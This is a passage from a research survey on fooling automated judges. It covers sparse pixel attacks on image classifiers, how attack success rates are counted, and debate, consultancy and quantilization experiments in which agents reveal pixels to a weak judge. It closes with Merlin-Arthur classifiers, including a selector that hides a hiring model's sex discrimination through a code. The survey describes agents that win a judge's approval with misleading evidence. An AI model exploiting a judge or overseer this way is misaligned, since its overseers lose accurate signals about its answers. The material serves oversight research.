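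sTRADES training is slow because each training step needs 20 attack steps. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) tried a single attack step in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*. One of the resulting models correctly classified 90.4% of images under the one-step attack used in its training, but none under Sparse-AutoAttack.

Zhong and colleagues traced the failure to which pixels the one-step attack changes. Scaling those changes down did not produce successful attacks, but Sparse-AutoAttack broke the model by changing different pixels. Training against L0 changes is also unusually unstable. A small update to the model can shift its weakest points to another part of the image, which abruptly changes the direction of the next update. They found this instability even when the attack could change only one pixel.

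To fix this, they made the training target smoother. They used soft labels, which spread some probability over the other classes, and trained on clean images as well as attacked ones. They also added random noise to the images. The one-step method then reached 63.0% under Sparse-AutoAttack after 50 minutes of training. With similar additions, the 20-step method reached 65.5% but took more than five hours to train.

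Even this better model was wrong on 34.5% of images after an attacker changed 20 pixels, about 2% of the picture. Roughly half of those errors would have happened without an attack, since the model was right on only 82.2% of clean images, compared with about 94% for an undefended network of similar design. Its 65.5% accuracy under attack is probably a little too high, because GRS lowered the original sTRADES model's accuracy by another three points.

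### What an attack success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attacked cases in which the adversary gets the wrong verdict it wants. Researchers disagree about which cases to count in the denominator. For example, they might test two classifiers on the same 1,000 images but attack each one only on the images it gets right.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the attack | 800 | 950 |
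| Flipped by the attack | 600 | 722 |
| Success rate among images first classified correctly | 600/800 = 75% | 722/950 = 76% |
| Share of all images wrong after the attack | 800/1,000 = 80% | 772/1,000 = 77.2% |

In the experiment on classifier A, the rate is 75% or 80%, depending on the denominator. The denominator also changes which classifier looks more robust, because A has the lower success rate but B makes fewer errors in total.

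Croce and colleagues use the success rate to compare how many queries attacks need and the total error to measure robustness. Cinà and colleagues count an image the classifier already gets wrong as an attack with zero changes, so their success rates appear to include ordinary errors. For an adversary who wants a judge to accept bad answers, the natural denominator is the number of bad answers the judge would otherwise have rejected.

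The attacker's goal matters too. On ImageNet, an untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any of the 999 wrong classes, while a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong class. All the results above are for untargeted attacks. A judge that can only accept or reject has just one wrong verdict in each case, so the two kinds of attack are the same.

A budget should be stated with its unit. On one ImageNet network, Sparse-RS produced a 98.2% error rate with a budget of 50 pixels and 92.8% with a budget of 50 colour values. Small increases in the budget can also have a large effect. On the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, GRS left 6.0% of images correctly classified with five pixels and 0.1% with ten. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) recommends plotting accuracy against the whole range of budgets, since one model can be more robust than another at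 a small budget and less robust at a large one.

Which attack looks best can depend on the number of queries allowed. Cinà and colleagues gave Sparse-RS 2,000 queries and found σ-zero stronger in nearly every comparison. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gave Sparse-RS 10,000 queries and counted pixels instead of colour values. Sparse-RS then beat σ-zero on every CIFAR-10 classifier, but σ-zero stayed ahead on four of five ImageNet classifiers. Tests with a fixed pixel budget put σ-zero at some disadvantage because it searches for the smallest possible change, although any change within the budget that fools the classifier would count.

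More access to the model doesn't guarantee a stronger attack. Sparse-RS uses only the model's scores, yet it was far more effective against sTRADES than Sparse-PGD, which has full access. Training had made the model's gradients misleading without removing its errors, a problem known as gradient masking. In an extreme case that Croce and Hein found in 2019, an MNIST network with 15 pixels altered per image was right on 96% of images under SparseFool, 60% under PGD₀ and 0% under CornerSearch. Of these three attacks, only CornerSearch doesn't use gradients.

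Anyone who had tested that network with SparseFool alone would have thought it nearly invulnerable. Scionis and colleagues point out that a high score can come from a strong defence or a weak attack, and that testing with a fixed set of attacks does not show which. They therefore compare each combination of attacks with the best result from a larger pool. On L0 changes, their combinations achieve 98.1% to 99.8% of what the pool can do on models held back for testing. But the pool contains only three L0 attacks, all gradient-based, and leaves out Sparse-RS, so a combination could match it almost perfectly and still be far from the worst case.

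Researchers therefore expect a defence to be tested against an adaptive attack, one designed to break that defence by someone who knows how it works. Carlini and Wagner's attacks on defensive distillation established this practice. The one-step model's fall from 90.4% to zero is a more recent reason to require such tests.

The same standard applies to detectors. *USAD* (2026) describes a statistical method that flagged essentially all attacks by Sparse-PGD with budgets from 10 to 100 pixels. But in its published form, Sparse-PGD is designed only to fool the classifier. An attacker who knew about the detector would look for changes that fooled both, so these results are weak evidence about how often that attacker would succeed.

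### How far the comparison with judges goes

Two features of image classifiers make these attacks possible, and many judges share them. The first is that an attacker has many items to choose from. A long transcript has as many words as an ImageNet photograph has pixels. The second is a fixed decision rule, which gives the same image the same score every time and so lets Sparse-RS build on each small gain. An attacker can do the same with a frozen judge that returns a numerical score, without knowing how the judge works inside.

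Some judges are harder to fool by trial and error. If a judge returns only "accept" or "reject", the attacker can't tell from most failed attempts whether they are getting closer. If its verdict on the same input varies, the attacker has to repeat queries to separate real gains from luck. A developer can also limit the number of queries or retrain the judge between them, although a judge used in training has to answer a great many queries.

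The attacker may also have less freedom over each item. The pixel attacks above depend heavily on extreme colours, and GRS did worse when its developers replaced its chosen colours with random ones. A selector cannot choose values at all. An adversary who alters text can choose any word, but a strange word may make a reader suspicious. Short additions still sway language-model judges, as a later section describes.

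This restriction makes the selector's search much easier. There are only 58,905 ways to show 4 cells of 36, so a computer can test every one against a small classifier. But a misleading selection may not exist, and we can't infer how often one does from the success of pixel attacks.

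## Judges that see only the pixels an agent reveals

Two experiments have used judges that see only a few pixels or cells of a small image. In 2018, Irving and colleagues had two opposing agents choose what the judge saw. A new version in August 2026 also tested an agent with no opponent.

### A debate about six pixels

Language models in 2018 were not good enough to hold a debate, so Irving and colleagues had the debaters communicate through pixels. Both debaters see a white-on-black handwritten digit from MNIST that the judge can't see. Each debater names the digit it is arguing for, and then they take turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge has seen 4 or 6. They can mislead the judge by choosing which pixels to reveal, but they can't alter them.

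The judge is a small convolutional image classifier. It learned to recognise digits from 6 pixels drawn at random from the non-black part of each image, and was right 59.4% of the time. A second judge, which learned from 4 pixels, was right 48.2% of the time. Both judges' weights stayed fixed during the debates, and neither judge accounts for who picked the pixels.

One debater always argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. After the last pixel is revealed, the judge compares only its logits for the two named digits, and the digit with the higher logit wins. Irving and colleagues played nine games for each image, one for each false digit, and counted the image as a win for the liar if any of the nine lies succeeded.

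The debaters chose pixels by Monte Carlo tree search, which plays out many possible continuations of a game and concentrates on the moves that have worked best so far. Before each move, they tried 10,000 continuations and ran the real judge at the end of each one, so they could test how pixels would affect its verdict before revealing them.

In OpenAI's summary of the work, Irving and colleagues describe a game in which the image is a 5 and the liar claims it is a 6. The liar reveals pixels along the curve at the bottom, which would fit a 6. The honest debater replies with pixels in the top right corner, where most 6s have none, and the judge correctly chooses 5.

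The table compares the judge's accuracy on random pixels with the share of images on which the honest debater wins.

| Pixels shown | Random pixels | Debate without commitment | Debate with commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

These figures are averages over three runs of each game, because a liar with nine attempts also gains from luck in the search. Without averaging, the results with commitment are 83.8% and 87.7%.

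With commitment, the liar has to name its digit before the first pixel is revealed. Without commitment, the judge chooses among all ten digits, and the liar wins if the judge picks any wrong one. The liar can start by making the image look like a 6, then switch to another digit when the honest debater's pixels rule out a 6. Commitment leaves the honest debater only one digit to rule out in each game, and it can choose its pixels to do that.

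Commitment also makes the order of play matter less, which is a good sign by Kovařík and Carey's test. In the four-pixel game without commitment, the honest debater won 51.0% of the time when it moved first and 68.4% when it moved second. With commitment, it won 83.8% and 86.7% of the time, respectively.

### Why 8 and 9 make good lies

When the judge saw random pixels, its errors had no obvious pattern. The successful lies in debates were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. It was particularly easy to pass off a 5 as an 8, or a 4 as a 9.

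The rules of the game probably explain this. Most of the strokes in a 5 would also fit an 8, and the telling difference is the black gap where an 8 has another stroke. But the debaters are allowed to reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest debater can't show the gap.

Irving and colleagues expect honesty to win in general because an image is more likely to contain pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a lie. The 5 that looks like an 8 is an exception, because the best evidence that it is a 5 is something missing from the image. Consultancy in text has the same problem when the best reply to a claim is that the document never mentions something, since no single quotation can prove that.

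The 2018 experiment also does not show how much of the improvement came from having an opponent, because it compared the pixels that two opposed experts chose only with random pixels. A lone agent optimizing for the judge's approval might also have chosen pixels much more informative than random ones, or it might have found pixels that fooled the judge nearly every time.

### A lone selector

The 2026 experiment divides each image into 36 cells and shows the judge 4 of them. The judge is again a small convolutional network trained on random selections, and it assigns a probability to each of ten classes. Each choice of 4 cells is called a mask, and the experimenters computed the frozen judge's output for all 58,905 masks of every test image.

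In consultancy, the agent considers all ten classes and all the masks, then claims the class it can make the judge most confident in and shows the mask that does so. This is a form of open consultancy, since the agent chooses what to argue for. It doesn't favor false answers, and it claims the true class whenever that is the easiest one to convince the judge of. It is therefore more like a model trained only to win approval than like an attacker.

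In the debate, one agent claims a class and the two agents share the four cells. In this version, the opponent only tries to make the judge less confident in the claim and doesn't argue for any class.

Claim accuracy is how often the agent commits to the true class. It is the most important measure if developers use the judge to train an agent and then use the agent's answers without the judge.

The experiment covers MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Each also has a "whitened" version, in which a transformation gives every class the same average image and removes the simple correlations between pixels. A linear classifier can then do no better than chance, so the judge has to rely on more complicated patterns. The transformation uses each image's true class, even for test images, so the whitened versions are an artificial stress test.

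The table's "one random mask" and "best mask" columns give the judge's accuracy, and the other columns give claim accuracy. For the best mask, a helpful agent reveals the cells that make the judge most confident in the answer chosen by a separate classifier that sees the whole image. The debate column is for the version in which the agents take turns revealing one cell at a time.

| Images | One random mask | Average over all masks | Consultancy | Debate | Best mask |
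|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.59% | 93.53% | 90.44% | 95.30% | 99.24% |
| MNIST, whitened | 57.99% | 94.73% | 71.95% | 93.32% | 99.74% |
| FashionMNIST | 66.66% | 79.41% | 72.59% | 79.61% | 90.52% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.61% | 72.50% | 50.62% | 73.56% | 96.83% |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.30% | 49.09% | 40.86% | 47.83% | 70.15% |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.04% | 44.35% | 31.53% | 40.33% | 67.36% |

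The best-mask column shows that four cells are enough for this judge to be almost as accurate as a classifier that sees everything. But the agent in consultancy had access to the same masks and did much worse, because it also considered masks that support false classes.

On whitened FashionMNIST, the agent's claims were right less often than the weak judge's own guess from a single random mask of four cells, even though the agent could see the whole image and search every mask.

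The judges for the two versions of MNIST perform almost the same on random evidence, with 60.6% and 58.0% accuracy on one mask and 93.5% and 94.7% on the average. But full-strength consultancy lowers accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on plain MNIST and by 22.8 on the whitened version. A developer who tested both judges only on random masks would not have known that one was much easier to mislead.

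Consultancy also understates what a hostile selector could do, because the agent makes a false claim only when that claim beats every true one. The first column gives a minimum for the share of images that have a misleading mask. On plain MNIST, the judge is wrong on 39.4% of random masks. All of these errors come from images with at least one misleading mask. Even if the judge were wrong on every mask of those images, they would have to make up 39.4% of the total to produce that error rate. On whitened CIFAR-10, the minimum is 69%.

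The real shares are probably much higher, since these minimums assume that every mask of an affected image is misleading. A selector that can try every mask would succeed on all of these images if any wrong verdict counts as success.

### Averaging over random masks

The best simple alternative to choosing evidence is to average the judge's probability for each class over all 58,905 masks and pick the class with the highest average.

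A vote over many random masks does far better than one random mask because most of the judge's errors are scattered. In the same way, most random draws of three from the ten-item file give the right verdict, so a vote over all the draws is always right.

The average doesn't need all 58,905 masks. In a later set of runs with a different judge on whitened FashionMNIST, averaging over 256 random masks gave 64.4% accuracy, compared with 64.6% for all of them. (The section on random masking shows that this kind of average can also carry a certificate against altered cells.)

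However, averaging removes most of the judge's handicap, because each reading covers only four cells but 256 readings cover the whole image many times over. A judge might use this method instead of relying on a selector if it can draw its own random evidence, but not if it receives only what a consultant sends.

### Turning down the selector's strength

The 2026 experiment also varied how hard the agents optimized, using quantilization, a method that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer starts with a trusted way of choosing at random, such as imitating what a person might do, and picks at random from the top-ranked share of the options this produces, whereas an ordinary optimizer takes the best option.

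Quantilization limits the harm that optimization can add. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% can make any option at most 100 times as likely as it was under the trusted method. If the trusted method causes a disaster once in 10,000 choices, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100. The guarantee depends on the trusted method being safe, and it weakens as the quantilizer picks from a smaller top share.

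In the pixel experiment, the trusted method is to draw a mask at random. For each class, the agent ranks all the masks by the judge's confidence in that class and averages the top k scores. It claims the class with the highest average and shows one of that class's top k masks at random. Setting k to 1 gives full-strength consultancy, while setting it to 58,905 bases the claim on an equal average over all masks.

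A small example shows why the claims get worse as k shrinks. Suppose an image of a 7 has only ten masks. On nine of them, the judge gives 7 a probability of 0.90 and 1 a probability of 0.05. On the tenth, it gives 7 a probability of 0.03 and 1 a probability of 0.95.

| Masks the agent averages over | Judge's average confidence in 7 | Judge's average confidence in 1 | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.81 | 0.14 | 7 |
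| Top two for each digit | 0.90 | 0.50 | 7 |
| Top one for each digit | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1 |

The judge is nearly always right about this image, but the strongest agent finds the one mask on which it is confidently wrong. A real image has 58,905 possible masks and nine false classes, which makes about 530,000 combinations where the judge could be too confident in a false class. The strongest agent's result depends on the judge's most extreme mistake rather than on its usual behavior, which determines the average.

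Claim accuracy fell almost steadily on all six sets of images as the agent got stronger, and it never rose more than 0.17 points above its starting value. On these images, a lone selector therefore worked best when it did no selecting.

The results looked better when measured by the judge's own accuracy. On whitened MNIST, it rose from 58.0% on random masks to a peak of 79.5% as the agent selected clearer evidence, then fell to 72.0% at full strength. Accuracy also peaked most of the way to full strength and then fell on four of the other five sets, but on plain MNIST it kept rising up to full strength.

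Someone who tracked only the judge's accuracy would therefore have kept strengthening the agent for a long time while its claims became less accurate. At full strength, the judge and the agent's claims are equally accurate, because the agent then claims whichever class the judge prefers given the pixels it reveals.

### What the opponent adds

Debate's claim accuracy did not show the same decline. At full strength, it ranged from 4.0 points below the average over all masks to 1.8 points above it, and it was 4.8 to 22.9 points higher than consultancy's.

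The experimenters think the opponent mainly keeps the agent from using rare misleading masks. Suppose a false claim convinces the judge only if it sees four particular cells together. An agent choosing alone can show all four. In a debate where each side shows two, the agent can reveal two of them, but the opponent then chooses from 561 pairs of other cells and won't reveal the remaining two. The agent needs two cells that support its claim whatever the opponent adds, and on these images the true class is usually the one with such a pair.

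This is useful, but in theory debate should do much more, because an opponent should let a judge settle questions that no single agent could prove to it.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theory by counting the primes below a very large number. Alice states the total and how many primes lie in each half of the range. If her total is false, at least one of the two half counts must be false too, and Bob points to it. Alice then has to split that half in the same way, and so on. For a range of about a billion numbers, about 30 rounds are enough to reach a single number, and the judge only has to add the counts and check whether that number is prime. Alice could not have convinced the judge on her own without going through the whole range.

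With the frozen judge, debate seems to protect against bad masks more than it helps the judge answer harder questions. If it did help with harder questions, it should have clearly beaten the average over random masks, which doesn't depend on either agent's skill. But even when the experimenters chose the best strength for each set of images, with both agents equally strong, debate beat that average by at most 2.9 points, on whitened FashionMNIST. On four of the six sets, it was ahead by less than one point. The best mask did far better than both on most of the sets.

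Debate's protection may still be worth having, because consultancy matches debate only if someone knows to reduce its strength. The right setting was easy to find here because the experimenters had the true labels. Debate performed nearly as well at full strength without any tuning.

But the protection isn't complete. On whitened CIFAR-10, full-strength debate was still four points worse than the average. Irving and colleagues presented debate from the beginning as a way to get a training signal, not as a solution to adversarial examples.

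### Training the judge on selected evidence

The frozen judge was not trained to account for an agent choosing its evidence, so unlike a selection-aware judge in the bridge example, it could not treat what the opponent did not reveal as evidence.

Irving and colleagues deliberately kept their judge fixed, because training it alongside the agents requires the true answers, which debate is meant to do without. The 2026 experimenters accept that training the judge isn't a realistic procedure. They did it to test whether debate would keep its advantage once the judge was trained to account for how its evidence was chosen. If the advantage disappeared, it probably came from the frozen judge's weaknesses.

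In each round of training, the agents search for their best play against the current judge. The judge then sees the cells they chose, together with the true class, and takes one small learning step before the next round. Unlike the frozen judge, this judge also receives the agent's claim.

Consultancy recovered. The table gives claim accuracy on the two image sets for which the experimenters report full results. The last column shows the best of six forms of debate.

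| Images | Consultancy, frozen judge | Consultancy, trained judge | Debate, trained judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 90.4% | 94.4% | 94.1% |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 50.6% | 75.5% | 76.2% |

In a smaller run on CIFAR-10, debate scored 46.0% and consultancy 44.9%, a difference the experimenters estimate is not statistically significant. They conclude that no form of debate meaningfully beat consultancy once the judge had been trained.

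Consultancy may have recovered because the agent was weaker. Searching every mask at each training step would have been too slow, so the agent tried only 1,296 random masks for each image, about 2% of the total. The trained and frozen judges also had different network designs.

But weaker agents are an unlikely explanation, because claim accuracy rose when the judge was trained with a consultant that searched more masks. On whitened FashionMNIST, it rose from 73.6% with 324 masks to 76.6% with 1,296. On CIFAR-10, it rose from 44.9% with 144 masks to 47.0% with 1,296. With a frozen judge, by contrast, a stronger selector made the claims worse.

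These runs also allow a fair comparison with random evidence because the judges had the same network design. Consultancy with 1,296 masks beat the average over all masks by 12 points on whitened FashionMNIST, but by less than one point on CIFAR-10. A classifier that saw the whole image still beat consultancy by about 19 points on FashionMNIST and 20 on CIFAR-10. Training reduced the agent's exploitation of the judge, but four cells from an agent optimizing only for approval remained much less useful than four from a helpful agent.

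### How a trained judge uses the claim

The trained judge learned mostly to agree with the agent's claim, so its accuracy and the claim accuracy were almost identical in every version of the experiment.

If the judge believed every claim, the agent would have no reason to prefer true claims. Training on the true classes penalizes the judge for believing a false claim, so it learns to reject claims that the visible cells contradict. The agent then does best by making a claim that the cells don't contradict, which is usually the true one.

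The judge can check a claim only against the cells it is shown. If a false claim fits four cells better than the truth does, the agent will make it, and further training may not help because the judge cannot tell the difference. The next section considers judges that are allowed to refuse to answer in such cases.

The experimenters also tested whether judges do better when they know which agent revealed each cell. They trained some judges on the same kind of debate but shuffled the cells to hide which agent had chosen each one. When judges could not see the claim, those that knew who had revealed each cell were more accurate. On MNIST with two turns, they were right 92.3% of the time, compared with 87.0% for judges given shuffled cells. With four turns, the figures were 85.2% and 73.7%.

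When the judge could see the claim, the difference on MNIST shrank to 1.2 points or less. The information may have mattered when the claim was hidden mainly because it helped the judge work out what the agent was claiming.

### When both sides give the same answer

In 2018, Irving and colleagues assigned one debater the truth and the other a lie, so the two always disagreed. A developer who doesn't know the answer can't do this and has to let each agent choose. As a result, agents that committed to an answer in advance in 2026 could both choose the same one.

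In one version of the 2026 debate, the opponent also names a class before any cells appear, and each agent's score is the judge's confidence in that agent's class minus the judge's confidence in the other agent's class. If the first agent's claim is strong enough to beat any rival, the opponent does best to name the same class. Both agents then score zero whatever the judge sees, so neither has a reason to choose informative cells.

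When the judges couldn't see the claims, their accuracy on MNIST ended up at about 58%, slightly below the original judge's 60.6% on random cells. The claims were still right about 89% to 94% of the time, so the agents could identify the digit but had stopped showing the evidence for it.

The experimenters addressed this by having the opponent name its class only after all four cells were visible. The first agent then has to show good evidence, in case the judge comes to favor a rival class over its own. This raised the judge's accuracy to 87.8% in two-turn debates and 81.4% in four-turn ones. The opponent still has to offer an alternative answer, so it can't win just by raising doubts.

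Another design trained the judge to predict whether the agent's claim was correct instead of predicting the class itself. Claim accuracy fell to chance, about 10%, for ten of the thirteen judges, and the best of the other three reached only 20.4%. Training error still fell steadily throughout.

A likely explanation is that a judge can do this job well by learning that the claims are false. If the agents nearly always make false claims, a judge that always answers "wrong" is nearly always right, and it gives the agents no reason to change. The experimenters recommend training a judge to produce the answer that people want from the process, such as a probability for each class. They don't know how to do this for open-ended questions or questions with thousands of possible answers.

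Longer debates also did worse with trained judges. On whitened FashionMNIST, claim accuracy was about 75% to 76% with two turns and 65% to 68% with four. The experimenters have no clear explanation, but the limited search may be responsible, since each agent in a four-turn debate considered only six random cells at a time. When the agents searched every option against the frozen judge, accuracy at the two lengths differed by no more than about 0.3 points.

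### Small judges and informative images

The average over random masks is a strong competitor here partly because the evidence in an image is spread across many pixels. Even the worst of the frozen judges was right on 31% of single random masks, compared with 10% for guessing. In a book, by contrast, a random line will rarely help answer a specific question, and an average over many such lines may favour the wrong answer. Weakening a selector would then protect the judge from misleading evidence but leave it with almost nothing useful. An opponent that can find the relevant line might add much more there than it did on these images.

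The judges were also very small networks, and the agents could not explain anything to them. The experimenters tried a minimal form of argument by letting the agents attach a one-bit signal to each cell. The signals had no preset meaning, but the judge could learn one. Claim accuracy changed by at most 1.1 points, in no consistent direction. The signals mostly repeated the class the agent claimed, which the judge could already see.

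Human judges learn much more from a single pixel when the debaters can talk. Irving and colleagues built a website where two people argue about whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog, and each can reveal one pixel to a human judge. If Alice says a certain point is green and Bob knows it isn't, he can use his pixel to prove it. If he doesn't, he has in effect admitted she is right. One pixel can therefore discourage lying throughout the conversation, provided the judge understands what it means when Bob doesn't use it. Irving and colleagues played the game only informally, but found it extremely difficult to lie successfully.

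More capable automated judges may also be able to use a debate in ways that these networks can't. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested language models on code, logic and mathematics, and found that debate improved on consultancy only when the weak judge was above a certain level of capability. Claude Opus 4.5 was above that level when judging Opus 4.6, as was Gemini 3 Flash when judging Gemini 3.1 Pro.

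## Judges that may answer "don't know"

The judges in the pixel experiments had to lean towards some class even when the visible cells fitted two classes equally well. A judge that may abstain can answer "don't know" instead. In the ten-item file, such a judge could abstain unless it sees six items on the same side, which a hostile selector with only three items on its side can't supply.

But a judge that can read only three items would then have to abstain on every file. Abstaining replaces wrong verdicts with no verdict, and its value depends on how many right verdicts it also removes.

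### Two selectors and a judge

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, trained image classifiers to make this trade. An honest selector, Merlin, sends the judge, Arthur, a few pixels from an image, chosen to lead Arthur to the true class. A dishonest selector, Morgana, picks pixels from the same image to lead Arthur to a wrong class. Neither selector can change a pixel. Arthur receives one selection at a time without knowing who sent it, and names a class or answers "don't know".

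Two rates describe how well this works. Completeness is how often the judge names the true class when the honest selector chose the pixels. Soundness is how often it avoids naming a wrong class when the dishonest selector chose them, either by abstaining or by naming the true class. Wäldchen and colleagues measure each rate separately for every class and use the value for the worst class. Both rates are needed to assess a judge, because one that always abstains has perfect soundness and zero completeness.

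The terms come from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory in which a powerful prover tries to convince a limited verifier. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) explains that classical soundness requires that no prover can get the verifier to accept an invalid claim, except with small probability. The classifier's soundness is a weaker property because it is measured against one particular dishonest selector.

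### How a code forms and how it breaks

Suppose the judge has to tell photographs of boats from photographs of islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. The honest selector could send a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Once the judge has learned this code, it gets every photograph right, even though a patch of sea is no evidence that the photograph shows a boat. The judge is only decoding the selector's answer, much as the trained judges in the last section relied on the agent's claim.

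The dishonest selector can exploit the code by sending a patch of sky from a photograph of a boat, which makes the judge answer "island". Since the judge can't tell who sent a patch, its best response is to abstain on both sea and sky. The code is then useless to the honest selector, which has to send something that the dishonest selector can't find in the other class, such as part of a hull.

Wäldchen and colleagues saw this happen with handwritten digits from 1 to 5. When they trained the judge with only the honest selector, it made few errors even when the pixels it received carried little information about the digit. When they added the dishonest selector and kept its success rate below 5%, the code disappeared, and the judge made more errors on small selections.

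### The training loop

The judge is a neural network that divides its probability among the classes and "don't know". It first learns from whole images. Then, for each batch of training images:

1. Both selectors choose at most k pixels from each image, and the rest take a constant or random value.
2. The judge's penalty on the honest selection is −ln(p), where p is its probability for the true class.
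3. Its penalty on the dishonest selection is −ln(p + q), where q is its probability for "don't know".
4. The judge takes a learning step to reduce a weighted sum of the two penalties, with weight 1 − γ on the first and γ on the second.

If the judge gives the true class 0.70, "don't know" 0.20 and the wrong class 0.10, its penalty is 0.36 on an honest selection and 0.11 on a dishonest one. Wäldchen and colleagues set γ above 0.5 to favour soundness. After going through the selections, the judge trains on the whole images again, and the cycle repeats.

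The selectors can be optimizers that search for good pixels in each image separately, or neural networks that learn to predict them. The networks also take a learning step each round, so they keep adapting to the judge.

### A bound on how informative the evidence is

The guarantee concerns the precision of the honest selector's evidence. The selector chooses pixels from an image, and other images may have the same values at those pixels. Precision is the share of those other images that belong to the same class as the first. If there are two equally common classes, evidence that determines the class has a precision of 1, and useless evidence, like the patch of sea, has a precision of 0.5.

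Precision is hard to measure directly, because in most collections no two images share enough pixels. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that its average is at least

1 − ε_c − (κ/α)·ε_s / (1 − ε_c + (κ/α)·ε_s/B)

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| ε_c | Completeness error | How often the judge fails to name the true class on honest evidence |
| ε_s | Soundness error | How often the judge names a wrong class on dishonest evidence |
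| κ | Asymmetric feature correlation | How much more a set of features clusters in a few images of one class than in the other |
| α | Relative strength | How often the dishonest selector succeeds with images that contain usable evidence, divided by the honest selector's rate |
| B | Class imbalance | How many times as common the larger class is as the smaller |

The proof starts from all the evidence that convinces the judge that a photograph shows a boat. If the completeness error is 5%, at least 95% of boat photographs contain some of this evidence. A perfect dishonest selector would find any such evidence in an island photograph and fool the judge, so if the soundness error is 2%, at most 2% of island photographs contain any. As a collection, this evidence therefore strongly indicates a boat. The term α allows for a dishonest selector that sometimes misses evidence that would fool the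 judge, and κ allows for single pieces of evidence that are less informative than the whole collection.

With error rates of 5% and 2% and balanced classes, the results depend only on the ratio κ/α. The last column converts precision into bits of information, where one bit would be enough to settle the question.

| κ/α | Precision is at least | Information is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
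| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 39 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

At a ratio of 1, the calculation is 0.95 − 0.02/0.97, or about 0.93. At a ratio of 10, it is 0.95 − 0.20/1.15, or about 0.78. Class imbalance has a smaller effect than the ratio. If one class were four times as common as the other, the second result would fall from 0.78 to 0.75.

These are averages, so some selections can be much worse. An average of 0.93 guarantees only that about 65% of selections have a precision of at least 0.8.

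### Why the correlation term is needed

Two low error rates do not guarantee that the evidence is good. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample with 14 images in two classes. In the class "one fish or many fruit", six images each show a different fish and a seventh shows six different fruits. In the class "one fruit or many fish", six images each show a single fruit and a seventh shows all six fish.

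The honest selector sends a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever it can, and the judge answers accordingly. This works on the 12 images with a single item and fails on the two crowded images, which are also the only ones where the dishonest selector can fool the judge. Both error rates are therefore one in seven.

Yet every fish appears in exactly one image of each class, and so does every fruit. Seeing a particular fish therefore gives no information about the class, and the precision is 0.5. If κ were 1, the formula would give a precision of at least 0.71, which is false. κ is actually 6, because each fish appears in one of the six fish images in the first class but in the only fish image in the second. The bound then drops to 0.36, which is correct but too low to be useful. With 100 kinds of fish and 100 kinds of fruit, both error rates would fall below 1% and the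 precision would still be 0.5.

Wäldchen and colleagues also prove a guarantee without κ for a dishonest selector that fools the judge whenever some selection would. If the judge fails with one or both selectors on at most a share ε of the images, the evidence completely determines the class among the remaining images, which here are the 12 images with a single item. This selector has to check every possible selection, which is practical for small inputs. For example, a census record with 14 entries has only 3,432 sets of seven.

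### Tests on digits and on a biased hiring model

MNIST digits are simple enough that small groups of pixels recur across images, so precision can be measured and compared with the bound. Wäldchen and colleagues tested two pairs of digits, 2 against 4 and 6 against 9, and assumed that κ and α were about 1. In one example, 13 images shared the pixels selected from a 4, and all 13 were 4s. The measured precision stayed above the lower bound in every set-up.

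The bound was close to the measured value for large selections but much looser when the selectors could send only a few pixels, which is also when a guarantee for a weak judge would be most needed. One reason is that the judge tended to answer "don't know" for one of the two digits while still recognising the other. Because the formula uses the worse class, a judge with 95% completeness on 6s and 40% on 9s has a completeness error of 60%, and the bound can't exceed 0.40 even if all the evidence is excellent.

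The bound was also pessimistic when the honest selector was a network and the dishonest selector was an optimizer. The network had to apply what it learned on training images to new ones, while the optimizer could search each test image directly.

In the second test, Wäldchen and colleagues examined whether a model can discriminate and hide it. They used census records to train a judge to "hire" only men, while the honest selector sent one entry from each record. They then penalised the selector for sending the entry for sex.

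| Training | Penalty | What the selector sent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soundness ignored | 3.5 | Education for men, working hours for women | The judge discriminated through a code |
| Soundness at least 90% | 3.5 | Sex, despite the penalty | The judge discriminated openly |
| Soundness at least 90% | 10 | Other entries | Accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance |

The dishonest selector prevented accurate discrimination through a code. Six common tools for explaining a model's decisions did not provide this protection. Wäldchen and colleagues trained ordinary networks that predicted sex with about 98% accuracy while the tools gave little weight to the entry for sex.

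They had removed marital status and relationship from the records, since both strongly indicate sex. When they restored these fields, the heavily penalised selector reached 71% completeness, mostly by sending the relationship entry. This doesn't violate the guarantee, because "husband" is informative about sex, even though it may be evidence that nobody wants a judge to use.

### What the guarantee assumes

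The theorem covers two classes and assumes that each input has one correct class. The other two premises, about κ and α, are harder to satisfy.

Nobody can yet measure κ for a realistic dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues show that it can't exceed the number of different selections an image contains, but for selections of 4 cells out of 36 that limit is 58,905, and with the error rates above, the guarantee is useless once κ exceeds 39. They conjecture that when a dataset has a large κ, finding and exploiting it is too hard for the honest selector. This is unproven but plausible, since a code has to work on new images as well as training ones.

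The relative strength α depends on the dishonest selector used in the test. Suppose the selector fools the judge on only 2% of images because it misses four in five of its opportunities. With κ at 1, the guaranteed precision is then 0.85 instead of 0.93, and a tester who assumed equal strength would not notice the difference.

Giving both selectors the same algorithm doesn't ensure that they are equally strong. In an example from Wäldchen and colleagues, each image in one class has a few bright pixels whose values add up to a fixed number. The honest selector sends all of them. An image in the other class contains the same pixels among many other bright ones, so the dishonest selector has to find a group with the right total. This is the subset-sum problem, and no known method solves it quickly in every case.

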